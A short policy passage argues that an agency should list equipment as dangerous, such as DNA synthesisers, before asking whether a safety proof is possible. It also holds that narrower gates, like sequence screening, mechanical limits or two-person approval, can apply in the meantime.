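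For some equipment, nobody can write an adequate model yet. For example, biologists cannot reliably tell a DNA supplier whether a new sequence could help to make a dangerous organism. A gate at the supplier can still enforce a narrower rule, such as refusing known dangerous sequences, just as a gate at a payment system can cap hourly payments.

The agency should decide whether equipment is dangerous before it considers whether a proof is possible. If it listed only equipment that engineers can model well, it would include many tanks and leave out DNA synthesisers. Where a full proof is not possible, the agency could still require the owner to fit a mechanical limit, screen orders or have two people approve a command. The equipment would stay listed, and the agency could require a stronger proof once researchers had a model good enough to support it.
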